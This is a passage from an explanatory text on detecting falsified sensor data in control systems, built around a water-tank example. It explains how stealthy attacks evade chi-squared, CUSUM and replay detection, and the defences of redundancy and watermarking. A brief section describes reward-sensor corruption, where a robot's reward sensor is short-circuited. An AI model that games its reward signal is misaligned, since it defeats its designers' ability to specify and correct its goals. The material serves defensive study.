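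Checks over time are stronger because one starting state has to explain the whole record. A check on single moments lets the supplier describe a different possible state each time, even if the system could not move from one to the next. It also misses physical interference. If someone secretly opens the drain, each reading of the falling water level is true, and only the change between readings is suspicious. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that checks over time can work better even with fewer sensors. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the system and prove that the same attacks remain possible when the monitor injects test signals that the attacker doesn't know.

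Independent knowledge of the starting state rules out some of these alternatives. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2015) gives the example of a remotely controlled vehicle that must have been standing still before anyone switched it on. For the tank, someone could measure the depth by hand at the start, which would expose a gauge with a constant error. If the detector knows the starting state completely, an attack can stay hidden only by leaving the outputs exactly as they would have been without it. A supplier who controls only the gauge can't deceive anyone this way, but someone who secretly pumps in water and subtracts it from the readings can.

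Some errors pass the consistency check at first and fail it later. If the gauge reads 0.50 metres low and the inlet stays open, the readings look normal until the water reaches the rim. The reading then stays at 2.50 metres while water keeps flowing in, although a full tank should read 3.00 metres. The check detects the fault only after the tank has started to overflow.

### Noise and the price of fewer false alarms

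Real readings vary, so a check needs a limit on how much disagreement to accept. A common choice is the chi-squared alarm, which is the standard case in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017). For a single gauge, the alarm sounds if r²/σ² exceeds a threshold, where r is the residual and σ² is the normal variance of residuals from genuine readings. With several sensors, the formula also accounts for how their errors vary together. The designer sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms.

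Suppose ripples give the tank's residuals a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the residuals follow a bell curve, and the gauge reports once a minute:

| Chance of a false alarm per reading | False alarms | Largest residual that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 14 a day | 2.6 cm |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10 a week | 3.3 cm |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About one every two years | 4.9 cm |

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed deception, as simulations in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) also showed. The loss in detection looks small in the table, where making false alarms 10,000 times rarer less than doubles the error that a single reading can hide.

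Small errors can add up when they are repeated. Suppose the controller predicts each reading from its stored depth and the known flows, then moves the stored depth one fifth of the way from the prediction to the reading. A supplier can make every reading 2.6 centimetres lower than predicted. Each reading lowers the stored depth by about half a centimetre, and the controller lets in water to make up the difference. After 194 readings, or just over three hours, the true depth has risen by a metre and the tank overflows. An alarm with a threshold of 2.6 centimetres doesn't sound, because the residual never grows. Each prediction starts from a stored depth that the earlier false readings have already lowered.

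### Raising no alarms and raising the normal number

A supplier who never triggers the alarm may still look odd. With a threshold of 2.6 centimetres, genuine readings cause about 14 false alarms a day, and the chance of a day without one is about 1 in 2 million. The alarm doesn't check for this, but Hashemi and colleagues point out that an operator might notice the lack of alarms. They therefore distinguish a zero-alarm attack, which keeps every residual under the threshold, from a hidden attack, which triggers alarms at the normal rate.

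A hidden attack looks more natural and can also do more damage. It only has to match the usual alarm rate, so the residuals that trigger alarms can be any size. In the tank, a single reading that is a metre too low moves the stored depth by 20 centimetres, the same amount as 39 readings that stay just under the threshold. Staff who are used to 14 false alarms a day may dismiss the alarm it triggers. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) notes that such attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the system has further checks. One simple remedy is to stop readings that trigger an alarm from changing the stored depth.

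An attack that matches the alarm rate still alters the distribution of the residuals. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) tests for this by checking whether the residuals' signs and sizes vary as randomly as they should. In the tank, residuals from true data are negative about half the time, but a supplier who keeps pushing the stored depth down makes most of them negative.

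*Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Marelli, Sui and colleagues, 2020) establishes the limits of this approach. It calls an attack asymptotically detectable if the attack causes a lasting change in the statistics of the outputs, including how each output relates to those before and after it. A monitor with enough data can then become almost certain that something is wrong. An attack that ends is never detectable by this definition, because its effect on the long-run average shrinks to zero. A practical monitor instead uses a limited stretch of recent data, and its confidence depends on the length of that stretch and of the attack.

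If the supplier's false data has exactly the same statistics as honest data, the likelihood ratio is 1 and no test can tell them apart. Matching those statistics prevents the supplier from continually pushing the tank's stored depth in one direction. But the controller has still lost its only source of information about leaks and other disturbances, so the true depth can drift away from the stored depth without anyone steering it.

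### Measuring the harm that remains without an alarm

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes rating a detector by comparing the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time with the average time between false alarms. Designers often use the share of attacks caught, but the paper argues that this is the wrong measure against an attacker who knows the detector. Such an attacker adapts to whatever threshold the designer chooses, so the detector catches none of the attacks.

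They tried this on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a pump adds acid to control the water's pH, and a pH below 5 would damage the equipment. A simple model of the process, combined with a test that tracks residuals over time, detected every ordinary attack. They then designed attacks to stay under the detection threshold. Against two of the models, the attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. Against the most detailed model, this took more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely.

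Another stage has a tank that stops filling when its gauge reads 0.8 metres and overflows at 1.1, so a hidden error of 0.3 metres is enough to cause a spill. Urbina and colleagues launched 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. When the detector judged each reading separately, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. They got better results from a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which follows the rule

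S₊ = max(0, S + |r| − δ)

The score S rises when the size of a residual exceeds the allowance δ and falls when it doesn't, so small but persistent errors add up. With a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average, this test prevented a spill. More than eight false alarms a day from one tank might be tolerable in a laboratory, but a hundred such tanks would produce about 850 a day.

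A supplier can also exploit the cumulative sum. Honest residuals in the tank with ripples average 0.8 centimetres in size, so δ has to be larger than that, say 1 centimetre. A supplier can then keep every reading 1 centimetre below the prediction without raising the score. The stored depth falls by 0.2 centimetres with each reading, and the tank overflows after 500 readings, or a little over eight hours.

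Later work has extended this way of measuring detectors. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, review many versions of an impact metric, the worst loss an attacker can cause without triggering an alarm. For some systems the metric is infinite, so the alarm threshold does not limit the damage. They illustrate the metric's usefulness with seven connected reservoirs, where the alarm monitors the first but the operator cares about the level in the sixth. An attacker who tampers with the pump commands can badly disturb the sixth while the first stays within its limits.

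*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wrong a system's estimate can become if a supplier controls all its sensors and avoids triggering the alarm. In the paper's example, the error normally stays below 1.22. With an alarm threshold high enough to prevent all false alarms, the bound under attack is 19.37. The bound falls linearly as the threshold is lowered, but it would still be about 5 with a threshold close to zero, because the system has lost the true readings that normally correct its estimate.

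In one simulation, false data drove the system into an unsafe state when a safety mechanism allowed for an error of only 1.22. The system stayed safe when the mechanism allowed for 19.37, though such a wide margin can make a controller perform worse. Designers can also make the estimate respond less to each reading, which limits the effect of false readings but usually makes the estimate less accurate in normal use.

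Stafström and colleagues also prove that no such bound exists for processes that don't settle on their own. The tank is one of these, because extra water stays in it until something removes it. If the tank had an open outlet that let out more water as the depth rose, the process would correct itself and the error would be bounded.

These measures depend on which decision the false data are meant to change. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, calculate the least evidence a supplier must reveal to the detector for each unit of harm. They tested a hydraulic machine with 17 sensor channels, whose readings feed four predictions about the condition of its parts. One detector caught 82.8 per cent of random errors in single channels. But in 64.7 per cent of the pairings of a prediction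 with a set of one to four channels, someone who controlled those channels could change the prediction slightly with no immediate effect on the detector.

The detector had these blind spots because it used only 8 combinations of the 85 features calculated from the sensors. A version that used all 85 had none. A blind spot for small changes doesn't guarantee that a damaging attack is possible, so Chebolu and colleagues searched for complete attacks and found one in 94 of 680 test cases. When they used their measure to choose which cases to check first, ten checks typically found four of these failures, compared with none in random order. A simpler ranking that didn't use the detector did about as well, so the main advantage of their measure is that it also shows where the detector is weak.

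### The tank with an honest flow meter

Suppose the tank now has a flow meter that nobody has tampered with, which measures all the water entering and leaving. Each day the controller calculates the net volume added and compares it with the change in the gauge reading multiplied by the tank's area of 10 square metres. If 200 cubic metres pass through the tank each day and the meter may be wrong by half a per cent, the two figures can differ by 1 cubic metre a day even when nobody has falsified the data. The alarm sounds when the day's mismatch exceeds 1 cubic metre.

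This check catches the original drifting gauge quickly. The drift makes the controller add an extra 0.5 cubic metres of water an hour, so the mismatch reaches the limit after two hours, when the water level is only 10 centimetres too high.

A supplier who knows the limit can stay inside it by making the gauge drift more slowly. One extra cubic metre a day raises the water by 0.1 metres, so it takes 10 days to rise from 2.00 metres to the rim at 3.00. Without the balance check, the drifting gauge caused an overflow in 20 hours, so the check slows the steering to a twelfth of that speed but doesn't stop it.

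The daily balance does much better than the minute-by-minute alarm because it doesn't start each prediction from a depth that false readings have already shifted. A balance over a longer period wouldn't necessarily do better. If the meter always reads slightly high or low, its unintended error grows at the same steady rate as the supplier's false one, so the allowance has to grow too. A tighter daily limit would help if the designer bought a better meter, but it would cause false alarms with the existing one.

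The extra time is still useful if someone checks the gauge during it. If a person measured the depth by hand once a week and corrected the gauge, the hidden rise would never exceed 0.7 metres. Without these checks, the tank overflows on the tenth day even though every daily balance is within its limit.

Larger plants have gaps that this tank doesn't. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of a water treatment testbed in which balance rules and similar checks, learned from past data, flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. The checks missed attacks that affected stages without meters or stayed within normal noise. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit using data from a water distribution system, where 3 of 15 attacks used errors smaller than one standard deviation of the normal noise.

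### When the supplier controls the flow meter too

If the supplier controls the flow meter but not the gauge, the controller still receives the true depth and keeps the water at the right level. The supplier can cause false alarms or keep the balance from showing a real leak. A hidden leak could do harm, and so could false alarms, because staff who see too many may start to ignore them.

The check no longer protects the tank if the supplier controls both instruments. The supplier can report a steady depth of 2.00 metres and equal flows in and out while the inlet fills the tank. The reported volumes then balance exactly, and the tank overflows as soon as the inlet can deliver 10 cubic metres more than flows out. As with the two meters on the power lines, a real tank could produce the same readings.

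*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) gives a way to count how many independent ways a supplier can falsify data from sensors that track crowds. Each device the supplier controls adds one way to alter the data without contradicting the devices it doesn't control. A conservation law, such as the rule that people who enter a street must either leave it or still be there, can remove only a limited number of these. In the tank example, a supplier who controls the gauge has one way to falsify the data, and the volume balance removes it except for changes within the daily allowance. If the supplier also controls the flow meter, it has a second way, and the balance can't remove both. To restore the protection, the designer needs another measurement, such as the inlet pump's electricity use, and must check whether the same supplier could alter that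 too.

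## Counting the independent sources a system needs

A flow meter protects the tank only if the supplier doesn't control it too, so a designer may want more than two instruments. The number depends on whether they only need to detect false data or also need to work out the truth, which takes more honest sources.

Suppose five gauges measure the tank's depth, and accurate gauges always agree exactly. The true depth is 2.50 metres, but a supplier makes four of the gauges read 2.00. The fifth still reads 2.50, and this one accurate gauge is enough to show the controller that something is wrong. But the controller can't tell which depth is correct, because it would get the same readings if the depth were 2.00 metres and only the fifth gauge were wrong.

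The controller needs a majority of accurate gauges to recover the depth. If at most two of the five can be false, at least three show the true depth, and no false value can appear more than twice. If up to k gauges can be false, it takes k + 1 gauges to notice a conflict and 2k + 1 to recover the depth. A controller with only two gauges can respond to a disagreement by shutting the valves and calling for help, but it can't tell which gauge to trust.

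### Deriving both thresholds from error-correcting codes

Many systems have sensors that measure different things, so the controller can't just count matching readings. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, find the thresholds for such systems with the theory of error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair messages that arrive with some symbols wrong. A code has a list of permitted messages, called code words. Here, a code word is the full set of readings that honest sensors would give in one particular state of the world. The distance between two code words is the number of sensors whose readings differ. Let d be the smallest distance between any two code words:

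- **Detection:** To make one state look exactly like another, a supplier has to alter at least d readings. The system can therefore detect up to d − 1 corrupted sensors.
- **Correction:** If the supplier alters fewer than d/2 readings, the result is still closer to the true code word than to any other, so the system can recover the true state. With d/2 or more, the result can be just as close to a false one.

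Suppose a system has p sensors, and r is the smallest number such that any r of them determine the state. Two different states can then agree on at most r − 1 sensors, because states that agree on r sensors are the same. The smallest distance is therefore p − r + 1. For gauges that all measure depth, r is 1 and the distance is p, which gives the same thresholds as before.

Mishra and colleagues give an example with five sensors, any two of which determine the state. The distance is 4, so the system can detect up to three corrupted sensors but correct only one. A straight beam with five sensors spaced one metre apart illustrates why. The sensors measure the beam's height in centimetres, and any two heights determine where the whole beam lies.

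| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Sensor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level beam** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Tilted beam** | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| **Readings received** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The readings fit a level beam if sensors 4 and 5 are false, and a tilted beam if sensors 2 and 3 are false. Each explanation requires two false sensors, so the system can't choose between them. If only sensor 5 had been false, the other four would have fitted a level beam, and any other straight line would have fitted at most two readings.

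If three sensors are false, the two genuine ones still determine the line, so a false reading off that line reveals the conflict. A supplier that controls four sensors can match the tilted beam exactly, and the system will detect no conflict.

Real sensors are noisy, so even uncorrupted ones give slightly inconsistent readings. To allow for this, Mishra and colleagues assume that at most k of the p sensors are corrupted and test every group of p − k. For each group, they estimate the state and check whether the residuals over a long period are as small as noise alone would make them. A group that passes may still contain a corrupted sensor. But if the system meets the condition for correction, the group also contains enough uncorrupted sensors to determine the state, and these keep the estimate close to the true state.

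They prove that the long-run average error is no larger than the error from the least informative group of p − k honest sensors. No method can guarantee better, because a supplier could set every corrupted reading to zero and leave only the honest ones. The proof assumes that the same sensors stay corrupted. The method can be slow because the number of groups grows quickly. With 15 sensors, five of them possibly false, there are 3,003 groups, although a more efficient search was about ten times faster in a simulation of that size.

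### Whether a system can recover from a corrupted majority

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) states that correct recovery is impossible when half or more of the sensors are corrupted. If three of six gauges read 2.00 metres and the other three read 2.50, either group could be the corrupted one.

Wei Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, reports recovering the state in simulations where four or even five of six sensors were false. The method starts by guessing which four are false and calculating the state from the other two, repeating this for all 15 possible guesses. If any two sensors are enough to determine the state, at least one of the 15 answers must be right.

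Liu calls the state "correctable" at this stage, but also acknowledges that a list with only one right answer doesn't show which one it is. The paper offers two ways to choose:

- **Look for repeated answers.** If each sensor's record is enough to determine the state, the system can calculate one answer from each. In the simulation with four false sensors, the two honest ones gave the same answer and the false ones gave four different answers.
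- **Check the answers over time.** The true state must change according to the system's laws of motion, so the system can discard any candidate that doesn't. This test found the true state even when five sensors were false.

Both tests work only if the false sensors don't support one another. If a supplier made four sensors report what they would have read in one false state, that state would appear four times and the true one only twice. The false state would also obey the laws of motion. Liu argues that this would be very hard, because the supplier would need exact knowledge of the system and would have to solve the right equations and alter the right sensors at every step. As with the power grid, these practical obstacles don't guarantee that the system will recover the truth.

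Liu also states that recovery is certain when more than half of the answers in the list are calculated from honest sensors alone. This can't happen once half the sensors are false, because every group of honest sensors then has a matching group of false ones. The limit Shoukry and Tabuada describe therefore still holds for a supplier who can coordinate the false readings. Liu's tests may be useful against faults and careless tampering, where false readings are unlikely to agree.

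### Learning about one state from another

The same majority rule applies to agents that learn from rewards. Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem covers agents that learn a state's reward only while in that state. If the shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor, the robot never receives a reliable report of the reward for standing in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of a different state. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. The agent might also learn from stories about what people value, or by watching what an expert chooses.

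They assume that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, not on which state the report is about. Let q be the largest number of states that may be corrupt. They prove that an agent able to travel between all the states can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from either of these:

- at least one state that the designers have made safe from corruption
- more than 2q states, since at most q of the reports can be wrong and the majority must be right

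Under these conditions, the Bayesian agent has a long-run regret of zero per step, whereas in the earlier theorem the agent could lose almost all the available reward.

Their smallest example has two states, each worth either 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt:

| | Report received in state 1 | Report received in state 2 | Possible true rewards of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary feedback** | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
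| **Decoupled feedback** | State 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

With ordinary feedback, either report could be false, so the agent can rule out only "1 and 0", which would make both reports false. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than "0 and 1" would mean that both states were corrupt, so the agent knows both rewards.

The example works only because the reports agree. Here 2q is 2, so two states are not enough to meet the theorem's condition. If the agent had instead received a report in state 2 that both states were worth 1, it would know that one state was corrupt and that state 2 was worth 1, but not whether state 1 was worth 0 or 1. It could find out by observing state 1 from a third state.

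Decoupling doesn't help if the person giving the feedback is mistaken. Someone who wrongly thinks that robots belong in showers will tell the robot so in every room. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling such errors requires different assumptions. They also point out that an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

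### Sources that tell different listeners different things

In all these examples, one system receives every report. Safety-critical systems often use several computers that do the same calculation and vote on the result, so that one can fail without causing harm. The working computers need to start from the same inputs, but a faulty source can send a different value to each.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

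If one of three generals is a traitor, they can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that all loyal lieutenants do the same thing. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 says that his own order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 did receive an order to retreat, he has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor and gave both orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

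The same limit applies to larger groups, which need at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m traitors. For example, suppose a method worked for nine generals, three of them traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing the parts of three of the nine. One traitor among them would control only three parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

Four generals are enough for one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about:

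- **If a lieutenant is the traitor,** each loyal lieutenant receives the true order twice, once from the commander and once from the other loyal lieutenant. The traitor can supply only one false report.
- **If the commander is the traitor,** all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they all do the same thing.

Signatures reduce the number of generals needed. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed order undetected, a lieutenant can't lie about what a loyal commander told him. The lieutenants show each other their signed orders, so they can tell if the commander signed two different ones. They then apply a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating when the orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues prove that this works for any number of traitors, although the problem is only meaningful if at least two generals are loyal.

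| Aim | Number needed if k may be false | Number needed if one may be false |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a conflict between gauges that measure the same thing | k + 1 | 2 |
| Recover the value from those gauges | 2k + 1 | 3 |
| Agree on a value using unsigned messages | 3k + 1 | 4 |
| Agree on a value using signed messages | k + 2 | 3 |

Four computers connected to one gauge could all agree on a false depth, and a signature would prove only that the reading came from that gauge. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several separate input devices for any important input. The computers still need an agreement method even if they are all connected to the same wire, because a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some of them read as 0 and others as 1.

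### Checking that the sources are independent

These thresholds depend on the number of false sources, but one act or fault may corrupt several at once. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that failures with a shared cause can cancel the benefits of spare components. At Taum Sauk, loose pipes lifted the level gauges and made them read low together, so another gauge on the same pipes might not have helped.

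Suppose each of three gauges has a 1 per cent chance of being false. If the gauges are independent, the chance that both gauges in a particular pair are false is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. There are three pairs, so the chance of a false majority is about 0.03 per cent.

If a tenth of that 1 per cent comes from a cause that corrupts all the gauges together, that cause alone produces a false majority 0.1 per cent of the time. The remaining 0.9 per cent chance of an independent error in each gauge adds about 0.02 per cent, for a total of 0.12 per cent, or four times the original figure. Engineers call this way of splitting errors the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say it is the usual choice in practice because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

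| Chance of a false majority | Three gauges | Five gauges |
|---|---|---|
| **All causes are separate** | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| **A tenth of each gauge's risk is shared** | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Adding two gauges makes a false majority about 30 times less likely if the gauges are independent, but barely helps if they share a cause of error. With a shared cause, even a thousand gauges couldn't reduce the risk below 0.1 per cent, so the designer would do better to remove that cause.

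Probabilities like these suit accidental faults. A deliberate supplier will look for whichever shared weakness is easiest to exploit, so an assessor should count how many separate acts it would take to corrupt a majority:

1. For each source, trace the information back from the system to the world. List everything that could change it on the way, including the sensor, its mounting, power supply, software, vendor and network, the people who can alter its settings, and any earlier report that it copies.
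2. Mark everything that appears on more than one list.
3. For each marked item, work out how many sources would become false if a single act or fault corrupted it.
4. Find the smallest number of separate acts or faults that would corrupt a majority of the sources.

For example, a controller might take a majority vote among five reports of the tank's depth. Gauges A, B and C send their readings over the plant's network, a contractor's website republishes gauge A's reading, and an employee measures the depth by hand. Someone who controls the network can change four of the five reports and outvote the employee. Against that person, the five reports count as only two independent sources, which can reveal a conflict but not resolve it.

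Moving gauge C to a separate line would create three groups: gauges A and B with the website, gauge C, and the employee. The controller would then have to give each group one vote. If it still gave each report a vote, the first group would have three of the five and could outvote the others.

A shared cause of error can be hard to see when the sources look different. Two news sites may have copied the same press release, and gauges with different brand names may run the same software. Three copies of one language model that read the same document are a poor substitute for three independent sources, because a false document or a flaw in the model could make all three wrong.

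*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the shared cause of a software failure from the coupling mechanism that makes it affect several components at about the same time. Three gauges might contain the same bug, but they all start giving false readings together only if they receive the update that triggers it on the same day. A designer who can't find every bug can still install updates one gauge at a time and compare the readings after each.

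Past errors can also reveal a shared cause. If the three gauges are independent, a particular pair should be false together about once in 10,000 readings. If a tenth of their risk is shared, this should happen about 11 times in 10,000. The assessor needs a trustworthy record of the true depth to check this, and the record can't reveal a weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

### Sources that want opposite things

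Sources that fail independently may still have reasons to mislead. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between such sources brings out all the relevant information. They consider parties whose claims the decision-maker can verify, so each party can withhold information but can't invent it.

The supplier who flipped a tails-biased coin 30 times and reported only the ten heads could make a credulous receiver 99.9 per cent sure that the coin favoured heads. Suppose a rival who wants the opposite conclusion saw the same flips and reports the 20 tails. The receiver is just as credulous but now has the complete record. The odds that the coin favours heads fall to 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 per cent, although neither party was trying to inform the receiver.

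A similar argument applies to a court that has to set damages, where the claimant wants a high figure and the defendant a low one. If the judge is about to award too much, the defendant has a reason to produce the missing evidence, and if she is about to award too little, the claimant does. The judge doesn't need to think about why either side has stayed silent. But the argument makes several assumptions:

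- Whenever the judge is about to make a mistake, someone who would benefit from correcting it has the necessary evidence.
- That person can prove that the evidence is genuine.
- The judge waits until both sides have finished.
- She reaches the right decision once she has seen everything.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. They also find that a sophisticated decision-maker who understands the issue and knows what the parties want may not need competition. In the earlier game with a secret number, for instance, a sufficiently sceptical receiver could in theory manage with only one sender.

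The protection fails if the parties compete on one question but share an interest in another. Two builders bidding to rebuild a wall will each point out the flaws in the other's plan. If the wall doesn't need rebuilding, neither has a reason to say so, and a credulous client will pay for unnecessary work. A sceptical client might notice that neither builder has provided evidence that the wall is unsafe. Adding a third builder wouldn't help, but paying a surveyor who has nothing to gain from the work might.

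It also fails if the parties can't prove what they say. If the rival in the coin example can only assert that there were 20 tails, the supplier can assert that there were none. A receiver that believes everything then has two contradictory claims and no basis for choosing between them.

The economist Mark Thordal-Le Quement models a receiver who consults experts one after another and can't verify what they say. Some experts are unbiased and the others want to push the receiver's action as high as possible, but the receiver can't tell which are which. Each consultation costs something, so a biased expert tries to sound unbiased to discourage the receiver from asking anyone else. This makes each expert's advice less informative, and the receiver can end up worse off with more experts, more trustworthy experts or cheaper consultations.

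Two sides with opposed interests also can't correct a mistake they share. Suppose a tank's owner wants it full and a neighbour downhill wants it nearly empty, but both rely on the same faulty gauge. They will agree on the wrong depth even though they want different water levels.

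## Adding tests that the supplier of the data cannot predict

A guard who suspects that a security camera is showing old footage can switch the lights in the room off and on and watch the screen. If the picture doesn't change, it isn't live. The guard doesn't need a second camera for this. A system with a single source can test it in much the same way, by acting on the world and checking whether its inputs change as they should.

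### Why a recording passes ordinary checks

In a replay, the supplier records readings while a process runs normally, then sends them again while the real process changes. In the abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, the control engineer Bruno Sinopoli compared this to intruders playing back old security video. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack, then played them in a loop while the centrifuges spun fast enough to tear themselves apart.

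The supplier of a recording doesn't need to know how the process works, because every reading in it was once true. A consistency check compares the readings with the expected effects of the controller's commands. But the controller calculates its commands from the readings, so old readings lead it to issue the old commands again. The next readings in the recording then match the expected effects of those commands.

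If the controller also stores an earlier estimate, that estimate may not match the start of the recording, and the controller's first few commands will then differ from the old ones. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that if this mismatch fades, the alarm soon sounds no more often during a replay than in normal operation, but if it grows, the alarm is almost certain to sound.

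### A random movement of the valve

Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the controller's commands. Engineers now call this a physical watermark, after the hidden marks that identify the owner of a digital file.

Suppose the tank controller tosses a coin every minute. On heads it lets in an extra 0.1 cubic metres of water, which raises the depth by 1 centimetre, and on tails it drains the same amount. It keeps the results secret. It then takes each change in the gauge reading and subtracts the effect of its ordinary commands. Five minutes might look like this, in centimetres:

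| Secret movement | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remaining change, honest gauge** | +1.6 | −0.3 | −1.9 | +0.4 | −1.2 | 1.08 |
| **Remaining change, recording** | −0.8 | −1.4 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +0.3 | 0.22 |

The last column multiplies each remaining change by the secret movement above it and averages the results. Over time, this average approaches 1 for an honest gauge and 0 for a recording, which can't reflect coin tosses that happened after it was made.

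Suppose small variations in flow also change the depth at random, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre a minute. After 100 minutes, the average for an honest gauge will typically be within 0.1 of 1. For a recording, it will typically be within 0.14 of 0. The range is wider because the recording also contains the effects of old coin tosses. An alarm that sounds when the average is below 0.5 would miss a recording about once in 5,000 tests and would almost never sound for an honest gauge.

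The coin makes the same readings more likely under one explanation than the other, whereas without it the genuine gauge and the recording could be indistinguishable. Simulations in *Holistic Control and Management of Industrial Wireless Processes* showed that a watermark could reveal false readings in time to prevent an overflow in connected water tanks.

### What a secret signal can guarantee

A supplier that knows how the tank and the controller work can simulate a tank, add invented noise and report the simulated depth, all without a recording. Satchidanandan and Kumar point out that a controller without a secret signal can't detect this, because the invented noise could have been real. With a secret signal, the simulated depth will be wrong because the supplier doesn't know how much water entered the tank.

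They prove a general result for linear systems, in which effects add up and scale in proportion, with noise that follows a bell curve. The supplier may control every sensor and see the true state of the process. But the devices that carry out the commands, such as valves, must be honest, and the supplier must not know the secret signal. The controller runs two tests on the changes in the readings:

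- **Subtract the effects of all its commands, including the secret signal.** The average square of what remains should equal the variance of the natural noise.
- **Subtract the effects of its ordinary commands only.** The average square should now equal the variance of the noise plus the variance that the secret signal causes.

False data would normally make the first average too high. To prevent that, the supplier would have to cancel some of the natural noise. But it sees only the combined effect of the noise and the secret signal, so cancelling noise would also cancel part of the signal and make the second average too low. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that a supplier who passes both tests indefinitely can add only errors whose average square tends to zero.

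If the process is stable, so that disturbances fade without any control, the gap between the reported and true values also tends to zero on average. The tank isn't stable. Suppose a supplier makes the first change in the reading 1 centimetre too low, the second 1/√2 centimetres too low, the third 1/√3, and so on. The average square of these errors tends to zero, so the supplier passes both tests in the long run. But the errors add up to a metre after about 2,570 readings, and at one reading a minute the tank overflows in less than two days.

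The guarantee also sets no time limit on detection. The reading from the gauge that drifts by 0.05 metres an hour still rises and falls with the valve, so it passes the coin test. It would eventually fail the first of Satchidanandan and Kumar's tests, but probably only after more than 100,000 one-minute readings, and the tank overflows after 1,200. The volume balance with an honest flow meter catches this fault within hours, so a designer shouldn't replace that check with a watermark.

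### The cost and the detection rates

A random signal disturbs the process it protects. In the coin example, the secret movements have the same variance as the natural noise, so they double the variance of the depth and raise the typical deviation from 2.00 metres by about 41 per cent.

Liu, Mo and Johansson describe the trade-off for a standard type of controller. The loss in control performance and the average rise in the alarm's score during a replay are both proportional to the variance of the signal. A designer can set an acceptable loss and maximise detection, or set a required level of detection and minimise the loss. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) poses the same problem for controllers designed to take account of risk. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) reduce the loss in performance by limiting how often the system uses the signal.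 In their model, the best policy is to add the signal when the current probability of an attack passes one threshold and to raise the alarm when it passes a higher one.

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tried a watermark on a scaled-down city water network. Earlier work on the same network had shown that someone could steal water undetected by replaying all the readings and valve positions that the detector used. Ahmed and colleagues varied the valves feeding six consumer tanks at random between 25 and 45 per cent open. They then compared the distribution of the residuals with and without a replay:

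| Readings in each comparison | Replays detected, tanks 1 to 5 | Replays detected, tank 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67–88% | 53% |
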